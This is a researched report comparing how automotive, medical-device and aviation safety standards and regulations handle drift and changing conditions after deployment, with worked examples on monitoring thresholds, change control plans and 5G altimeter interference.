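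### ISO 21448 and its four scenario areas

ISO 21448 covers hazards that can arise without a malfunction, such as when fog limits what a car's sensors can detect. ISO issued a preliminary version in 2019 and the full standard in 2022, which still seems to be the current edition. It applies to functions that depend on complex sensors and algorithms to understand a situation, from driver assistance to fully driverless cars. It excludes airbags and stability control because engineers already have well-established ways to test them. ISO sells the full text, but a free preview contains the introduction, the definitions and the headings of every clause.

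In the standard's terms, the camera has a "functional insufficiency" and the fog is a "triggering condition". An insufficiency can be a technical limit, such as a sensor's range, or a gap in the specification. ISO's example of a gap is a system that cannot handle an uncommon road sign because the specification omits it. Triggering conditions may also build up gradually, so the definition can include slow drift.

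These terms locate the weakness in the vehicle, even when the weather triggers the failure. ISO acknowledges that one could regard functional insufficiencies as systematic faults, which would support calling a missed change in conditions a design defect. But the standard requires only the absence of *unreasonable* risk, which it defines by reference to "valid societal moral concepts". Showing that a car has an insufficiency is therefore not enough to show that its makers should have removed it.

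Developers sort driving scenarios into four areas, by whether they know of a scenario and whether it is hazardous:

| | Known to the developers | Unknown to the developers |
|---|---|---|
| Not hazardous | Area 1: heavy rain that the car has handled in tests | Area 4: an odd-looking trailer that the car would handle, though nobody has tried it |
| Hazardous | Area 2: low sun that blinds the camera | Area 3: a mirrored lorry that the camera would take for open road, before anyone has met one |

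The aim is to enlarge area 1 and shrink areas 2 and 3. When developers know that low sun blinds the camera, they can add a radar, disable the function at low sun angles or hand control to the driver. They then test again, and if the remaining risk is acceptable, the scenario counts as safe. They can't address the mirrored lorry until they have found it through long road tests, simulation and trials of unusual combinations of conditions. It then becomes a known hazard, and they treat it in the same way as the low sun.

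Statisticians can estimate how often new kinds of scenario will turn up, even though the unseen kinds can't be counted. Under the Good–Turing estimate, the chance that the next unusual encounter is of a new kind is roughly the number of kinds seen exactly once, divided by the total number of encounters. If test drivers have recorded 10,000 unusual encounters and 200 kinds occurred only once, the chance is about 2%. If another 10,000 encounters are recorded and 180 kinds have occurred only once across all 20,000, the chance falls to 0.9%. Doubling the testing would then have roughly halved the rate of surprises without coming close to ending them. This persistence of surprises is what the "heavy tail" that worries Koopman and Widen means in practice.

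The estimate is valid only while the distribution of encounters stays the same. When electric scooters become common in a city, new kinds of encounter appear that no test driver could have recorded, and the unknown hazardous area grows again although the car has not changed. A familiar hazard can also become more common. Developers may have accepted the risk from low sun because few customers drove west at dusk, but a new motorway could lead more of them to do so.

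Clause 13, new in the 2022 edition, covers the operation phase, when customers are using the function. Its headings include topics for observation and a process for evaluating and resolving problems, and the introduction gives field monitoring of incidents as an example. A maker therefore has to decide what to look for, judge whether a report from the road reveals an unreasonable risk, and deal with it if so. Engineers generally take this to include both assumptions that have become false since release and hazards that the developers missed.

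Clause 13 departs from judging a car only once, but it is short. ISO's table of contents places it on pages 55 to 57 of a document of about 180 pages. That leaves little room to specify how often a maker should check for problems or how bad a trend must get before the maker acts. The standard's scope also describes its contents as guidance on measures, which gives makers some freedom in how they respond.

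ISO 21448 is also less strict than Koopman and Widen about enforcing the operational design domain (ODD). If a driver switches on an automated system outside the ODD stated in the manual, the standard classes this as driver misuse, even if the car could have detected its location and blocked activation. But the standard covers reasonably foreseeable misuse, so the maker cannot just print a limit in the manual and ignore what drivers will do.

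### ISO/PAS 8800 and the training data

According to its introduction, ISO 21448 addresses concerns that are particularly relevant to machine learning, but a trained model's data is a source of error that a conventional program lacks. ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, adapts the two older standards to such models. A PAS, or publicly available specification, is a provisional form that ISO uses when a subject is changing too fast for a full standard. ISO also sells this text, but its public outline shows the approach.

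Developers treat a dataset much like a safety-related component. They write down what it must contain, analyse how gaps in it could cause harm, check the finished dataset against the requirements and maintain it afterwards. Under this approach, the developers of the pedestrian detector in Koopman and Widen's example should have asked how many people in yellow clothing the images had to include.

The specification treats a mismatch between the training data and road conditions as a possible cause of dangerous errors, so developers have to define the inputs that the model must handle and consider how it might respond to others. It also covers operation, during which makers collect field data, check whether the assumptions behind the safety argument still hold, and reassess a retrained model before releasing it.

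The written data requirements could help an investigator determine what went wrong. Suppose a car drives into freeway roadworks. If the requirements never mentioned roadworks, the specification was wrong from the start. If they did, but the dataset had no images of roadworks, the developers failed to follow their own plan. If the images were there but show a type of barrier that the road authority has since replaced, the roads have changed, and the investigator should ask whether anyone was monitoring for such changes. Without written requirements, a maker can describe all three cases as "drift", and that is hard to disprove.

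### UL 4600 and safety performance indicators

Makers who promise to monitor a car still have to decide which measurements would show that something is wrong. UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous vehicles first published in 2020, gives the most developed guidance on this choice. Koopman was its principal author.

The standard centres on the safety case and leaves the choice of technology to the maker. A safety performance indicator combines a measurement with a threshold and belongs to a particular claim in the safety case. If the measurement crosses the threshold, the claim may be false, even if nobody has been hurt. An ordinary statistic, such as kilometres driven per month, does not test a claim in this way.

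In an invented example, a robotaxi company claims in its safety case that its car detects roadworks too late to stop comfortably in at most one encounter in 1,000. In testing, the rate was 0.4 per 1,000. The fleet passes 20,000 roadworks a month, so the company expects 8 late detections a month if nothing has changed, and 20 if the rate has risen to the limit.

The company sets the threshold at 16. If late detections occur independently, a fleet that performs as it did in testing will reach 16 by chance in about 0.8% of months, or roughly once in ten years. If the rate has risen to the limit, the fleet has about an 84% chance of reaching 16 in the first month and about a 98% chance of reaching it within two months. With a lower threshold, the company would detect the change sooner, but its engineers would have to investigate more false alarms.

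When the count reaches 16, the plan requires the company to start keeping its cars away from roadworks on fast roads within 24 hours, while engineers examine the late detections. They might find that most come from one city that has introduced a new style of barrier. The company would then lift the restriction elsewhere, retrain the detector on images of the barrier, test it and amend the safety case.

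Counting is hard because the car's own log contains no detection, late or otherwise, if the car never recognises the new barriers. The indicator could then improve as the car gets worse, just as the alert count fell in the earlier example of a diagnostic test. The company needs an independent source, such as the city's register of roadworks or staff who review a sample of video. The example also assumes that somebody has made a claim about roadworks.

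Regulators are interested in indicators that give warning before a crash. In October 2026 the European Commission presented a test of two such indicators to the UN's working group on automated driving, according to GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a website that tracks vehicle regulation. The test used an American driving dataset with 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. The distance to the vehicle ahead separated crashes from normal driving with an AUC of 0.883, and the time left before a collision with an AUC of 0.832, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. These are good scores, but the dataset recorded people driving ordinary cars. An automated car may fail without following anyone too closely, for example by steering into a closed lane.

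### The UN regulations of 2026

A maker can ignore ISO and UL standards unless a contract, a regulator or a court gives it a reason to follow them. The UN regulations are meant to have legal force. The World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations adopted them on 24 June 2026 in two votes, because two treaties cover different groups of countries.

Regulation No. 185 belongs to a 1958 treaty with 62 parties, including Japan, Britain and the EU states. Under this treaty, one party's authority approves a type of vehicle before sale, and the other parties recognise the approval. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 contains the same technical rules for the parties to a 1998 treaty, including the United States, Canada and China. However, that treaty does not provide for mutual recognition, according to CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*.

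Regulation No. 185 was not yet in force in early December 2026. The United Nations (2026) sent the text to the treaty's parties on 30 July, and it becomes law at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of them object within six months. That many objections seem unlikely, since the parties that voted in June were unanimous. The European Union already has its own binding rules for fully automated vehicles, in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022).

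The UN rules largely avoid fixed tests. A Japanese co-chair of the drafting group explained that they rely more on a safety management system, a safety case and monitoring in service than on strict pass/fail criteria, according to the session reports in UNECE's *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). Within its ODD, the system must be at least as safe as a competent human driver and must prevent deaths and injuries that are reasonably foreseeable and preventable, as AUTOCRYPT's *The UN GTR for ADS* explains. This benchmark can change as human drivers adapt to new conditions on the road. If careful drivers learn to cope with electric scooters, a car that cannot do so falls behind the benchmark, even if it performs as well as it did when it was approved.

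### Leaving the operational design domain

The UN rules require the manufacturer to describe the operational design domain in terms of geography, road types, speed limits, weather, lighting and other road users, as Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) sets out. The rules distinguish features that rely on a "fallback user", a person who must be ready to take over, from features that must operate without one. If the fallback user does not respond, the car must reach a "mitigated risk condition", which usually means stopping.

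SAE's *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026), a proposal from an engineering association, states that both kinds of feature must aim to stop in a safe place and obey traffic rules after leaving the ODD. France already had a slightly stricter rule for cars with a driver. A traffic law quoted in a 2022 guide by DGITM, part of the French transport ministry, requires the system to ask the driver to take over when it predicts that its conditions of use will probably no longer be met during the manoeuvre.

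The UN rules come close on this point to Koopman and Widen's demand that a vehicle enforce its own limits. *Minimal Risk Condition for Safety Assurance of Automated Driving Systems* likewise argues that an ODD can limit the scope of a safety case only if the vehicle has ways to stay inside the ODD.

But an ODD contains only the conditions that somebody thought to list. A car that meets an unfamiliar barrier on a sunny freeway is still inside an ODD of "freeways in dry weather", so the rules on leaving the ODD do not apply. Those rules work well for changes that designers can name in advance, such as fog, snow and the edge of a map. Under the draft wording in UNECE's *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026), moving a car to a new area may need no change to the ODD if the area falls within the existing limits and the maker has considered its conditions. The draft treats areas with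 different traffic laws or behaviour separately, which would matter for the American car imported to Britain by its owner.

### Monitoring and reporting in service

In-service monitoring covers changes inside the ODD. The maker must have processes to monitor its systems, investigate safety-relevant events, report them to the authorities and use what it learns to revise its list of hazards. Each vehicle must also store safety-related data, and Sidley adds that the maker must supply the information needed to interpret it. This should keep operators from having to maintain systems that were designed without logs.

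The rules are less clear about how much decline is too much, because they contain no numerical performance requirements. A guidance document, due for adoption in March 2027, is to include reporting templates and thresholds for critical events. During the drafting, SAE proposed counting a decline in performance as an unreasonable risk only if an analysis of its frequency and severity shows such a risk within the declared ODD. This is sensible because authorities would otherwise be overwhelmed by reports of every minor fluctuation. It also lets the maker judge first, though the maker holds most of the data and would have to pay for a correction.

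These regulations do not cover driver-assistance systems. Separate UN rules for those systems, available on EUR-Lex, require the driver to supervise the system and the surroundings at all times. The driver is therefore supposed to notice if the system fails because of fog or a new barrier.

The instruments compare as follows:

| Instrument | Must makers anticipate change? | Must someone detect it in operation? | Who must act? | Is it binding? |
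|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | Only through estimates of how often situations occur | Malfunctions only | Maker | No, though contracts often require it |
| ISO 21448 | Yes, by searching for unknown hazardous scenarios | Yes, through field monitoring | Maker | No |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Yes, in data requirements and analysis | Yes, for trained models | Maker | No, and provisional |
| UL 4600 | Yes, as part of the safety case | Yes, through indicators with thresholds | Maker, with operators supplying data | No |
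| UN Regulation No. 185 | Yes, for foreseeable conditions in the ODD | Yes, by the car at the edge of the ODD and by the maker within it | Maker, which reports to the authority | Yes, where a treaty party applies it, expected from January 2027 |
| Global Technical Regulation No. 26 | As above | As above | As above | Only once a country adopts it |

All six standards put the main duty on the maker. They depart from the strict release-date view to varying degrees, ISO 26262 the least. None includes a rule that missing a change makes the design defective. A court or regulator could use them as a list of what a careful maker does, including searching for unknown hazards, writing down data requirements and setting indicators with thresholds.

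### What critics and drafters say is missing

SAE, which helped to write the UN rules, pointed out that they do not require a report when a car reaches a mitigated risk condition but stops in an unsafe place, partly because the regulation does not define an unsafe place. It also does not require a report of conflicts with other traffic while the car is stopping. A manufacturer could therefore arguably leave out some incidents like those in San Francisco, where stopped robotaxis blocked fire engines. The drafting group has agreed to look further at stopping places that may have contributed to a collision.

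The British government has found a more basic problem in Regulation No. 185, which has no provisions on how an authority should assess some of its requirements. Britain listed these requirements in a September 2026 paper that GlobalAutoRegs summarises. Requiring makers to monitor their vehicles achieves little if no one knows how to check that they have complied. In another paper, Britain raised open questions about what a driverless feature should record after it leaves its ODD. GlobalAutoRegs and other public records of the drafting list much other work left for later, including the description of ODDs, the safety case and in-service monitoring.

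Japan has asked for special attention to end-to-end machine learning systems, in which a single model does everything from reading the camera images to choosing the manoeuvre. Investigators may be unable to reproduce such a model's errors or find their cause, which would make it hard to tell whether a change in the environment was responsible. The Netherlands has proposed auditing how companies manage their data, models and monitoring, partly so that authorities would not need to approve every updated model again. Makers could then correct drift faster, but each correction would receive less outside checking.

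Others doubt that anyone is ready to do the monitoring. *After-deployment continuous assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (2026), by Connected Automated Driving, a European research network, describes safety assessment of cars in use as still "conceptual, not yet operational". Periodic inspections were designed for worn brakes and tyres, and a garage cannot test whether a trained model still recognises the barriers on local roads. The EU-funded project CERTAIN is developing a system for this purpose. *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), by the FIA, which represents motoring clubs, calls the regulations a beginning and warns against treating them as proof that the technology works.

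The group responsible for the next phase is due to hold its first meeting in The Hague on 7 December 2026 and must deliver its proposals by January 2029. China already has a mandatory national standard for automated driving, published on 30 July 2026, which applies to new types of vehicle from July 2027 and to all types a year later, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

The UN vote does not by itself change the law in the United States, where Waymo's recalls over freeway roadworks took place. The NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) says that each party to the 1998 treaty is expected to start a national process and to give written notice if it cannot adopt the rules. Sidley, an American law firm, thinks the country will almost certainly not adopt them, partly because federal vehicle standards must be specific and objective, which a safety case is not. The agency is instead updating its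 voluntary guidance, with possible chapters on roadworks and on monitoring after deployment, and is taking comments until July 2027. For now, its main way to make a company correct a missed change is its power to order a recall.

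## Standards for medical devices

Makers of medical devices have been required for decades to follow up on their products after sale, far longer than makers of automated cars. The rules work fairly well when a device visibly fails and harms a patient, but less well when it becomes slightly less accurate for everyone, because there may be no single event to report.

### ISO 14971 and the risk file

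ISO 14971 is the international standard for managing the risks of medical devices. A manufacturer lists the ways a device could hurt someone, estimates how likely and how severe each harm would be, reduces the risks that are too high, and weighs the rest against the benefits. It records this work in a risk management file, which it must maintain for as long as the device is in use.

After selling a device, the manufacturer must actively collect information about it from users, service staff, published research and other sources, and compare it with the file. If the information reveals a new hazard, or shows that a risk is no longer acceptable, the manufacturer must reopen the analysis and consider what to do about devices already in use.

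Suppose a wearable heart monitor misses 5% of dangerous rhythms, and a fifth of those misses lead to serious harm. If 1 wearer in 1,000 has a dangerous rhythm each month, the risk of serious harm from a miss is 0.001 × 0.05 × 0.2, or 1 in 100,000 per wearer per month. If doctors start prescribing the monitor to sicker patients, of whom 1 in 200 has a dangerous rhythm each month, the risk rises to 5 in 100,000, even though the monitor is just as accurate. A manufacturer that had set its limit at 2 in 100,000 would then have to reassess the device. The benefit has also grown, since the monitor now catches five times as many dangerous rhythms per wearer, so the manufacturer may reasonably keep selling it.

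But ISO 14971 lets the manufacturer choose what information to collect and how often. A manufacturer that relied on complaints would probably never learn that the people wearing its device had become sicker.

IEC 62304 covers the software inside medical devices, including its maintenance. Before release, developers must have a plan for receiving feedback, deciding whether it reveals a problem and analysing any change they make in response. A problem can be any behaviour that a user considers unsafe or unsuitable, even if the software meets its specification, so drift counts as one once somebody reports it. Developers must also track updates to other companies' software that they have built into the product. This requirement would not have helped with the mammography upgrade, which was outside the AI product.

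AAMI 34971, a guide from American and British standards bodies, explains how to apply ISO 14971 to machine learning. It adds no requirements, but it describes hazards that a manufacturer might otherwise overlook, including unrepresentative data, users who trust the output too much, and drift. A manufacturer that has this guide can hardly argue that drift in general was unforeseeable, but it can still argue that a particular change was.

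It is difficult to tell from public records how widely manufacturers follow such standards. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* (Lin, Jain and colleagues, 2025) examined the FDA's published summaries for 691 AI devices that reached the US market by July 2023. Half of the devices had no reported adherence to any international safety standard, although some manufacturers may have followed one without mentioning it.

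### When the FDA requires a monitoring plan

US law requires manufacturers to report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions, and to run a quality system that covers design changes and corrective action. In most cases, manufacturers can choose whether to check for a decline in accuracy before anyone is hurt.

The FDA's draft guidance *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (January 2025) recommends that manufacturers monitor the performance of their devices after sale. It lists possible causes of a decline in performance, such as changes in patients, disease prevalence, input data and how people use the device. Users may not notice the decline if the device works with little human involvement, or if one clinician sees its prediction and another sees what happens to the patient. The FDA concludes that testing before sale may not completely control these risks.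 It also accepts that manufacturers cannot fully control the places where people use their devices, and that drift does not always endanger patients.

The advice on design is that developers should, where the risk justifies it, test how well a model performs under reasonably foreseeable changes in its inputs and conditions of use. They should also report results separately for each type of equipment, such as each brand of camera. Testing and reporting a breast-screening AI this way might have shown its developer before release that its threshold depended on the X-ray software.

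A monitoring plan describes how the manufacturer will measure performance in use, watch for likely causes of change, correct problems promptly and inform users. Whether the FDA requires one depends on the device's route to market:

| Route | Devices that use it | Is a monitoring plan required? |
|---|---|---|
| 510(k) clearance | Those substantially equivalent to a device already on the market | Generally not, unless the FDA's rules for that type of device call for one |
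| De Novo classification | New types with low or moderate risk | Sometimes, and the FDA can then require one for later devices of the same type |
| Premarket approval | High-risk devices | Sometimes, as a condition of approval |

Of the 691 devices that Lin and colleagues studied, 668 came through the 510(k) route and only three through premarket approval. Most AI devices can therefore reach American patients without the FDA seeing a plan for detecting drift.

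The guidance was not final by October 2026, and no final version appears to have come out by early December. Taylor (2026) reported in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that the FDA had put the guidance on a lower-priority list for fiscal year 2026, then moved it to the top-priority list for 2027. Manufacturers could depart from even a final version's recommendations if they met the legal requirements in another way.

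### A change control plan, step by step

A manufacturer that detects drift may need the FDA's permission to correct it, because a significant change to a device normally requires a new submission. In 2022, Congress created an exception that lets a manufacturer submit a predetermined change control plan with its original application and later make the changes in the plan without applying again. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) explains what a plan for an AI device should contain. The agency reissued this guidance on 18 August 2025, according to the National Law Review's *FDA Final Guidance on PCCP* (2025).

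Consider an invented breast-screening AI that works with two models of X-ray machine. Its maker expects their suppliers to upgrade the image software every few years, and prepares for this as follows:

1. The maker describes the planned change. It may set a new decision threshold after an upgrade to either machine, but may not retrain the model or extend it to other machines.
2. It writes a protocol for making the change. Staff will collect mammograms from at least three clinics with the new software, use some of them to choose a threshold and test it on the rest. The AI must still find at least 85% of cancers and recall no more than 6% of women. The protocol also covers how the maker will deliver the update and inform clinics.
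3. It assesses the impact. A new threshold could spare women needless tests, but one set too high would miss cancers, and a clinic might install the wrong version. The maker explains how it will limit each risk.
4. The FDA reviews the plan together with the device and authorises both.
5. A supplier upgrades its software two years later, and the maker follows the protocol. If the new threshold passes, the maker releases it, updates the instructions and keeps a record. If it fails, the maker cannot release it under the plan, and may have to tell clinics to stop using the AI with the upgraded machines.

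Evaluation takes the longest. Suppose the AI normally recalls 5% of women and the upgrade triples that share. Among 500 mammograms, it would then recall about 75 women instead of 25, so a busy clinic would notice the problem within days. But if 6 women in every 1,000 have cancer, the maker needs mammograms from about 33,000 women to test the AI on 200 cancers. Even then, a measured sensitivity of 90% would have a margin of error of about four percentage points. The maker could restore the old recall rate long before it could show that the AI still found enough cancers. Clinics could shorten the wait by keeping raw X-ray data from past patients, if the supplier's new software can reprocess it.

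Such a plan permits a correction but does not require anyone to look for the problem. It also covers only the changes the maker has described. *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) notes that the guidance sets out when a modification still needs a new submission. In this example, adding a third model of X-ray machine would probably need one.

The plan could also matter in a later dispute about fault. A maker that wrote a procedure for X-ray upgrades foresaw them, so it could not call the resulting errors unforeseeable if it failed to monitor for upgrades. This might discourage some makers from writing plans, but a maker without one could be asked why it had not foreseen a problem that its competitors had.

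### From a request for comment to a monitoring network

In September 2025 the FDA asked the public how to measure the performance of AI devices in use. It acknowledged that developers evaluate many devices mainly on past data or fixed benchmarks, which cannot predict how a device will behave as conditions change. It asked which measurements people used, where they got the data, what result would trigger a closer look and how they responded to a decline. It was particularly interested in methods already in use on a large scale. Such basic questions suggest that the FDA did not yet consider any method established, so it would be harsh to call a device defective for lacking a standard monitor at that time.

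The American Hospital Association (AHA) replied that oversight should focus on higher-risk devices and consider the limited resources of rural hospitals, as 24x7 reported. Others have asked for stronger regulatory powers. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026) reports that Congress ordered the FDA to assess whether it needs new legal authority to oversee these devices after deployment. In August 2026, the FDA published a discussion paper on devices that use generative AI and again asked for comments on monitoring (FDA, 2026).

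The most practical result so far is a contract with ECRI, a non-profit patient-safety organisation, which formally announced it on 3 December 2026 (ECRI, 2026). In November, ECRI's chief executive had said that it was recruiting hospitals to help develop a way to measure how devices perform over time (*ECRI says it will work with the FDA*, Health Data Management, 2026). *FDA Contracts Post-Market AI Monitoring Infrastructure* (Yesil, 2026) reports that recruitment will run until March 2027 and that ECRI will analyse 12 months of data and publish the results on public dashboards. If the 12 months begin after recruitment ends, full results are unlikely before 2028.

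Pooling data this way could reveal a decline that no single hospital has enough patients to detect. ECRI has also extended its voluntary problem-reporting network to AI tools, but staff can report only the problems they notice.

### European surveillance and the AI Act

The European Union's Medical Device Regulation requires every manufacturer to gather and analyse data on a device's safety and performance throughout its life. Manufacturers must summarise their findings at least once a year for higher-risk devices and at least every two years for devices in the class below. All manufacturers must use the data to update their assessment of risks and benefits and, where necessary, the device's design and instructions.

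The regulation is better suited to drift than the American reporting rules in one respect, because its definition of an incident includes a deterioration in a device's performance, even if nothing has broken. Manufacturers must also report a statistically significant rise in less serious incidents if it could alter the balance of risks and benefits. They must choose the statistical method and observation period in advance, much as the robotaxi company did with its threshold for late detections. However, a trend is visible only if people record the incidents, and a cancer that an AI misses may not be recorded for years.

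The EU's AI Act adds duties for AI devices that an outside body must assess before sale, which includes most diagnostic software. Three of its articles bear directly on drift:

- Article 9 requires risk management throughout the system's life. The manufacturer must consider known and reasonably foreseeable risks, along with any others that emerge from monitoring.
- Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness, which the system must maintain consistently throughout its life. It must also be as resilient as possible to errors that arise in its environment.
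- Article 72 requires the manufacturer to collect and analyse performance data so that it can check whether the system still meets the Act's requirements.

Together, Articles 15 and 72 come close to imposing a legal duty to look for drift. If a model's accuracy falls below an appropriate level because hospitals have changed their equipment, the model arguably no longer complies with Article 15, even though nobody has altered it. This is closer to the demanding view of design than anything in the American rules. But what counts as "appropriate" is debatable, and a manufacturer may be able to meet Article 15 by correcting the model promptly.

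The Act also requires systems to keep automatic logs, so designers must include the records needed for monitoring. Hospitals must monitor a system according to its instructions and inform the manufacturer of risks. If a system continues to learn, changes that the manufacturer specified at the first assessment do not require a new assessment. The FDA's change control plans are similar. Manufacturers can combine the monitoring required by Article 72 with the surveillance they already carry out under the device regulation.

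None of these duties yet applies to medical devices. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the rules for high-risk AI by a year, to 2 August 2028, for products with their own EU safety laws. Devices already on the market when the rules take effect will come under them only if their design later changes significantly. This exemption is awkward because drift can occur without a design change. The device regulation will still cover exempt devices.

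The duties may also change again before 2028. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed moving medical devices to a part of the Act where most of its requirements would apply only if incorporated into device law.

### What reports and recalls have detected

If existing systems reliably caught drift, some sign of it should appear in the FDA's public database of adverse events. In *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025) linked 943 reports from 2010 to 2023 to a set of 823 AI devices. Two products, one that identifies microbes from laboratory samples and one that measures blood sugar, accounted for 594 of the reports (63%). Babic and colleagues warn against concluding that these two products are especially bad, because the database does not show how often people use each device and the products' makers may report more diligently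 than others.

About 91% of the reports described malfunctions. Babic and colleagues argue that drift fits poorly into this category, which regulators developed for hardware such as stents and artificial hips. US rules define a malfunction as a failure to meet specifications or otherwise perform as intended. Failure to perform as intended could include drift, but a single case seldom reveals drift. If an AI used to find 90% of tumours and now finds 80%, a doctor who discovers a missed tumour cannot tell whether the AI would have missed it before.

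The reports also lack details an investigator would need. All 943 omitted the location of the event, 32% omitted the date, and 73% did not indicate whether the reporter was a health professional. Without places and dates, nobody can check whether errors began after a hospital changed its equipment. These gaps were more common than in reports on other devices.

Even so, some of the reports may reflect a changing environment. Many reports about the microbe identifier described misidentifications, which seemed to stem from gaps in its reference library of known organisms. An organism may be missing because the developers left it out or because nobody had described it yet. For example, older laboratory systems misidentified *Candida auris*, a dangerous yeast first described in 2009, as other species. The remedy was to update the library, which counts as upkeep if the maker does it promptly.

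The evidence from recalls is similar. Lin and colleagues found that manufacturers had recalled 40 of the 691 devices in the study, 113 times in total, and that 75% of the recalls were due to software problems. They give an example of a reason for each recalled device, such as flipped images, wrong doses or a weak battery. They don't mention a change in patients, clinical practice or connected equipment in any of these examples. One device's low sensitivity delayed diagnoses, but the description is too short to tell whether its sensitivity had always been low.

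Another study, summarised in the AHA's *Keep an Eye on Clinical Validation Gaps in AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2025), covered 950 devices and found 182 recall events affecting 60 of them. About 43% of the recalls occurred within a year of authorisation. These early recalls probably stem more from faults present at release, or from first use in unfamiliar hospitals, than from slow change. The 43% figure may overstate the importance of early faults, though, because many AI devices are too new to have had a late recall.

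Drift may be absent from these records because it rarely causes serious harm or because nobody recognises it. The second explanation is probably at least partly right, since researchers who looked for drift, as in the mammography study, have found large effects that no individual report would have revealed. Manufacturers also need a reliable baseline to measure a decline in performance, but Hayes (2025), in *Study*, reports that clinical performance studies were available for only 56% of 903 AI devices when the FDA cleared them.

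Researchers would struggle to repeat this work in Europe, where most incident reports are not public. These studies also cover only software that the FDA has authorised as a medical device, and US law exempts some programs that advise clinicians. Epic's sepsis model reached hospitals without FDA clearance, so the surge of alerts in Michigan would not have appeared in these figures.

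## Standards for aviation

Aviation regulators use separate safety processes before and after they approve a type of aircraft. Before approval, the manufacturer must show that the design meets requirements written for stated conditions, a process called design assurance. After approval, a system called continuing airworthiness handles dangers discovered in service. This division suits worn parts and hidden faults, but it worked less well when the American government let mobile-phone companies transmit near the frequencies that aircraft use to measure their height.

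### Design assurance

ARP4754B, a guide from SAE, describes how to develop an aircraft and its systems. Engineers first ask what would happen if each function failed, for example if an instrument showed 200 feet when the aircraft was at 50. A companion guide, ARP4761A, gives the methods for this analysis. On a large airliner, a failure that could destroy the aircraft must be extremely improbable, which regulators usually take to mean less than once in a billion flight hours. The severity of a failure also determines how rigorously engineers must develop the parts involved. DO-178C applies this to software, and at the strictest level developers must trace all of the code to requirements and test it against them.

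Besides verification, ARP4754B calls for validation, which checks that the requirements are correct and complete and covers the assumptions behind them, including those about the operating environment. This gives aviation a formal step for examining design assumptions, but engineers carry it out before approval. Another SAE guide, ARP5150, describes how to keep assessing safety in service, but it is only a recommended practice.

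DO-160 covers the physical environment. Laboratories heat, freeze, shake and soak equipment, and expose it to radio energy, at levels that depend on where in the aircraft it will sit. The radio tests mostly concern energy that enters through the casing and wiring. Each receiver's own performance standard covers what it picks up through its antenna. The standards for radio altimeters dated from 1974 and 1980 and did not require altimeters to withstand strong signals in neighbouring frequency bands, so an altimeter could pass every test and still be vulnerable to interference from those signals.

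### Continuing airworthiness

Once an aircraft type is in service, its maker must report dangerous failures and its operators must maintain and inspect it. If the regulator finds an unsafe condition that is likely to exist or develop in other aircraft of the same design, it issues an airworthiness directive, a binding order to inspect or change the aircraft or to stop using it in certain ways.

Like a vehicle recall, a directive requires no finding of carelessness. A recall obliges the maker to correct the car free of charge, whereas a directive binds the aircraft's owner or operator, who usually pays for the work unless a warranty or goodwill offer covers it. Aviation law thus puts much of the duty of upkeep on the operator. It also relies heavily on reports of problems. An airline can follow its maintenance programme perfectly without anyone checking whether conditions outside the aircraft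 still match the assumptions made in 1974.

### Radio altimeters and 5G

A radio altimeter, unlike a barometric one, sends a weak signal towards the ground and times the echo to measure the height above whatever is directly below. Automatic landing systems use this height to determine when to raise the nose and reduce power. Collision-avoidance and ground-proximity warnings also depend on it.

Radio altimeters operate between 4.2 and 4.4 gigahertz. Until 2020, the neighbouring frequencies carried satellite transmissions and other low-powered signals, which did not interfere with altimeters, according to *Requirements for Interference-Tolerant Radio Altimeter Systems* (2026), a rule from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). In March 2020 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which allots radio spectrum, opened the band from 3.7 to 3.98 gigahertz to high-powered mobile networks,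 leaving a gap of 0.22 gigahertz between them and the altimeter band. The FCC had seen some laboratory results suggesting a problem, but it concluded that well-designed altimeters should not ordinarily suffer significant interference, and told the aviation industry to prepare for the change.

In October 2020 RTCA, the American body that writes many avionics standards, published a study of the danger. Researchers had fed simulated phone signals into altimeters in a laboratory to find how much each could tolerate. RTCA then calculated how much interference an aircraft would receive from phone masts along its flight path. In the worst cases, the signal exceeded the safe limit by 14 decibels for airliners, 48 for smaller aeroplanes and 45 for helicopters. Decibels are logarithmic:

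ratio of powers = 10^(decibels / 10)

The excess was therefore about 25-fold for airliners, 63,000-fold for smaller aeroplanes and 32,000-fold for helicopters. RTCA concluded that harmful interference was a major risk to all types of civil aircraft and could cause fatal accidents.

CTIA, the wireless industry's association, objected that RTCA had combined unlikely assumptions and based its limits on the altimeters most vulnerable to interference. It also noted that nearly 40 countries already used similar frequencies for 5G without reports of harmful interference. The FAA replied that conditions abroad were different. France, for example, allowed less power, kept masts further from the final approach and required antennas near airports to tilt downwards. Both arguments have merit. A worst-case figure is a poor measure of the risk on a typical flight, but interference could cause a crash if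 it happened even once in the last few feet of a landing in fog.

### What the FAA ordered

In December 2021, weeks before the 5G networks switched on, the FAA prohibited automatic landings and certain other low-visibility operations wherever it had issued a notice of 5G interference. The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; Transport and Commuter Category Airplanes* (2026) explains that pilots and automatic systems might both fail to detect a false height reading close to the ground. Phone companies delayed their launch and then limited transmissions around airports.

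A second directive, in May 2023, extended the prohibition to the entire contiguous United States from July 2023 for aircraft without interference-tolerant altimeters. Airlines also had to modify their aircraft by February 2024 to keep flying there, even in clear weather. The FAA worried that repeated false alarms from systems such as collision avoidance would desensitise crews.

The airlines finished this work by September 2023, according to the aviation magazine Airways. Some aircraft needed only two or three filters, which the FAA priced at about $14,000 each, including labour. Others needed new altimeters, at up to $120,000 per aircraft. Aircraft operators had no right to compensation from the phone companies, whereas satellite companies were due up to $9.7 billion from the winners of the spectrum auction for leaving the band early.

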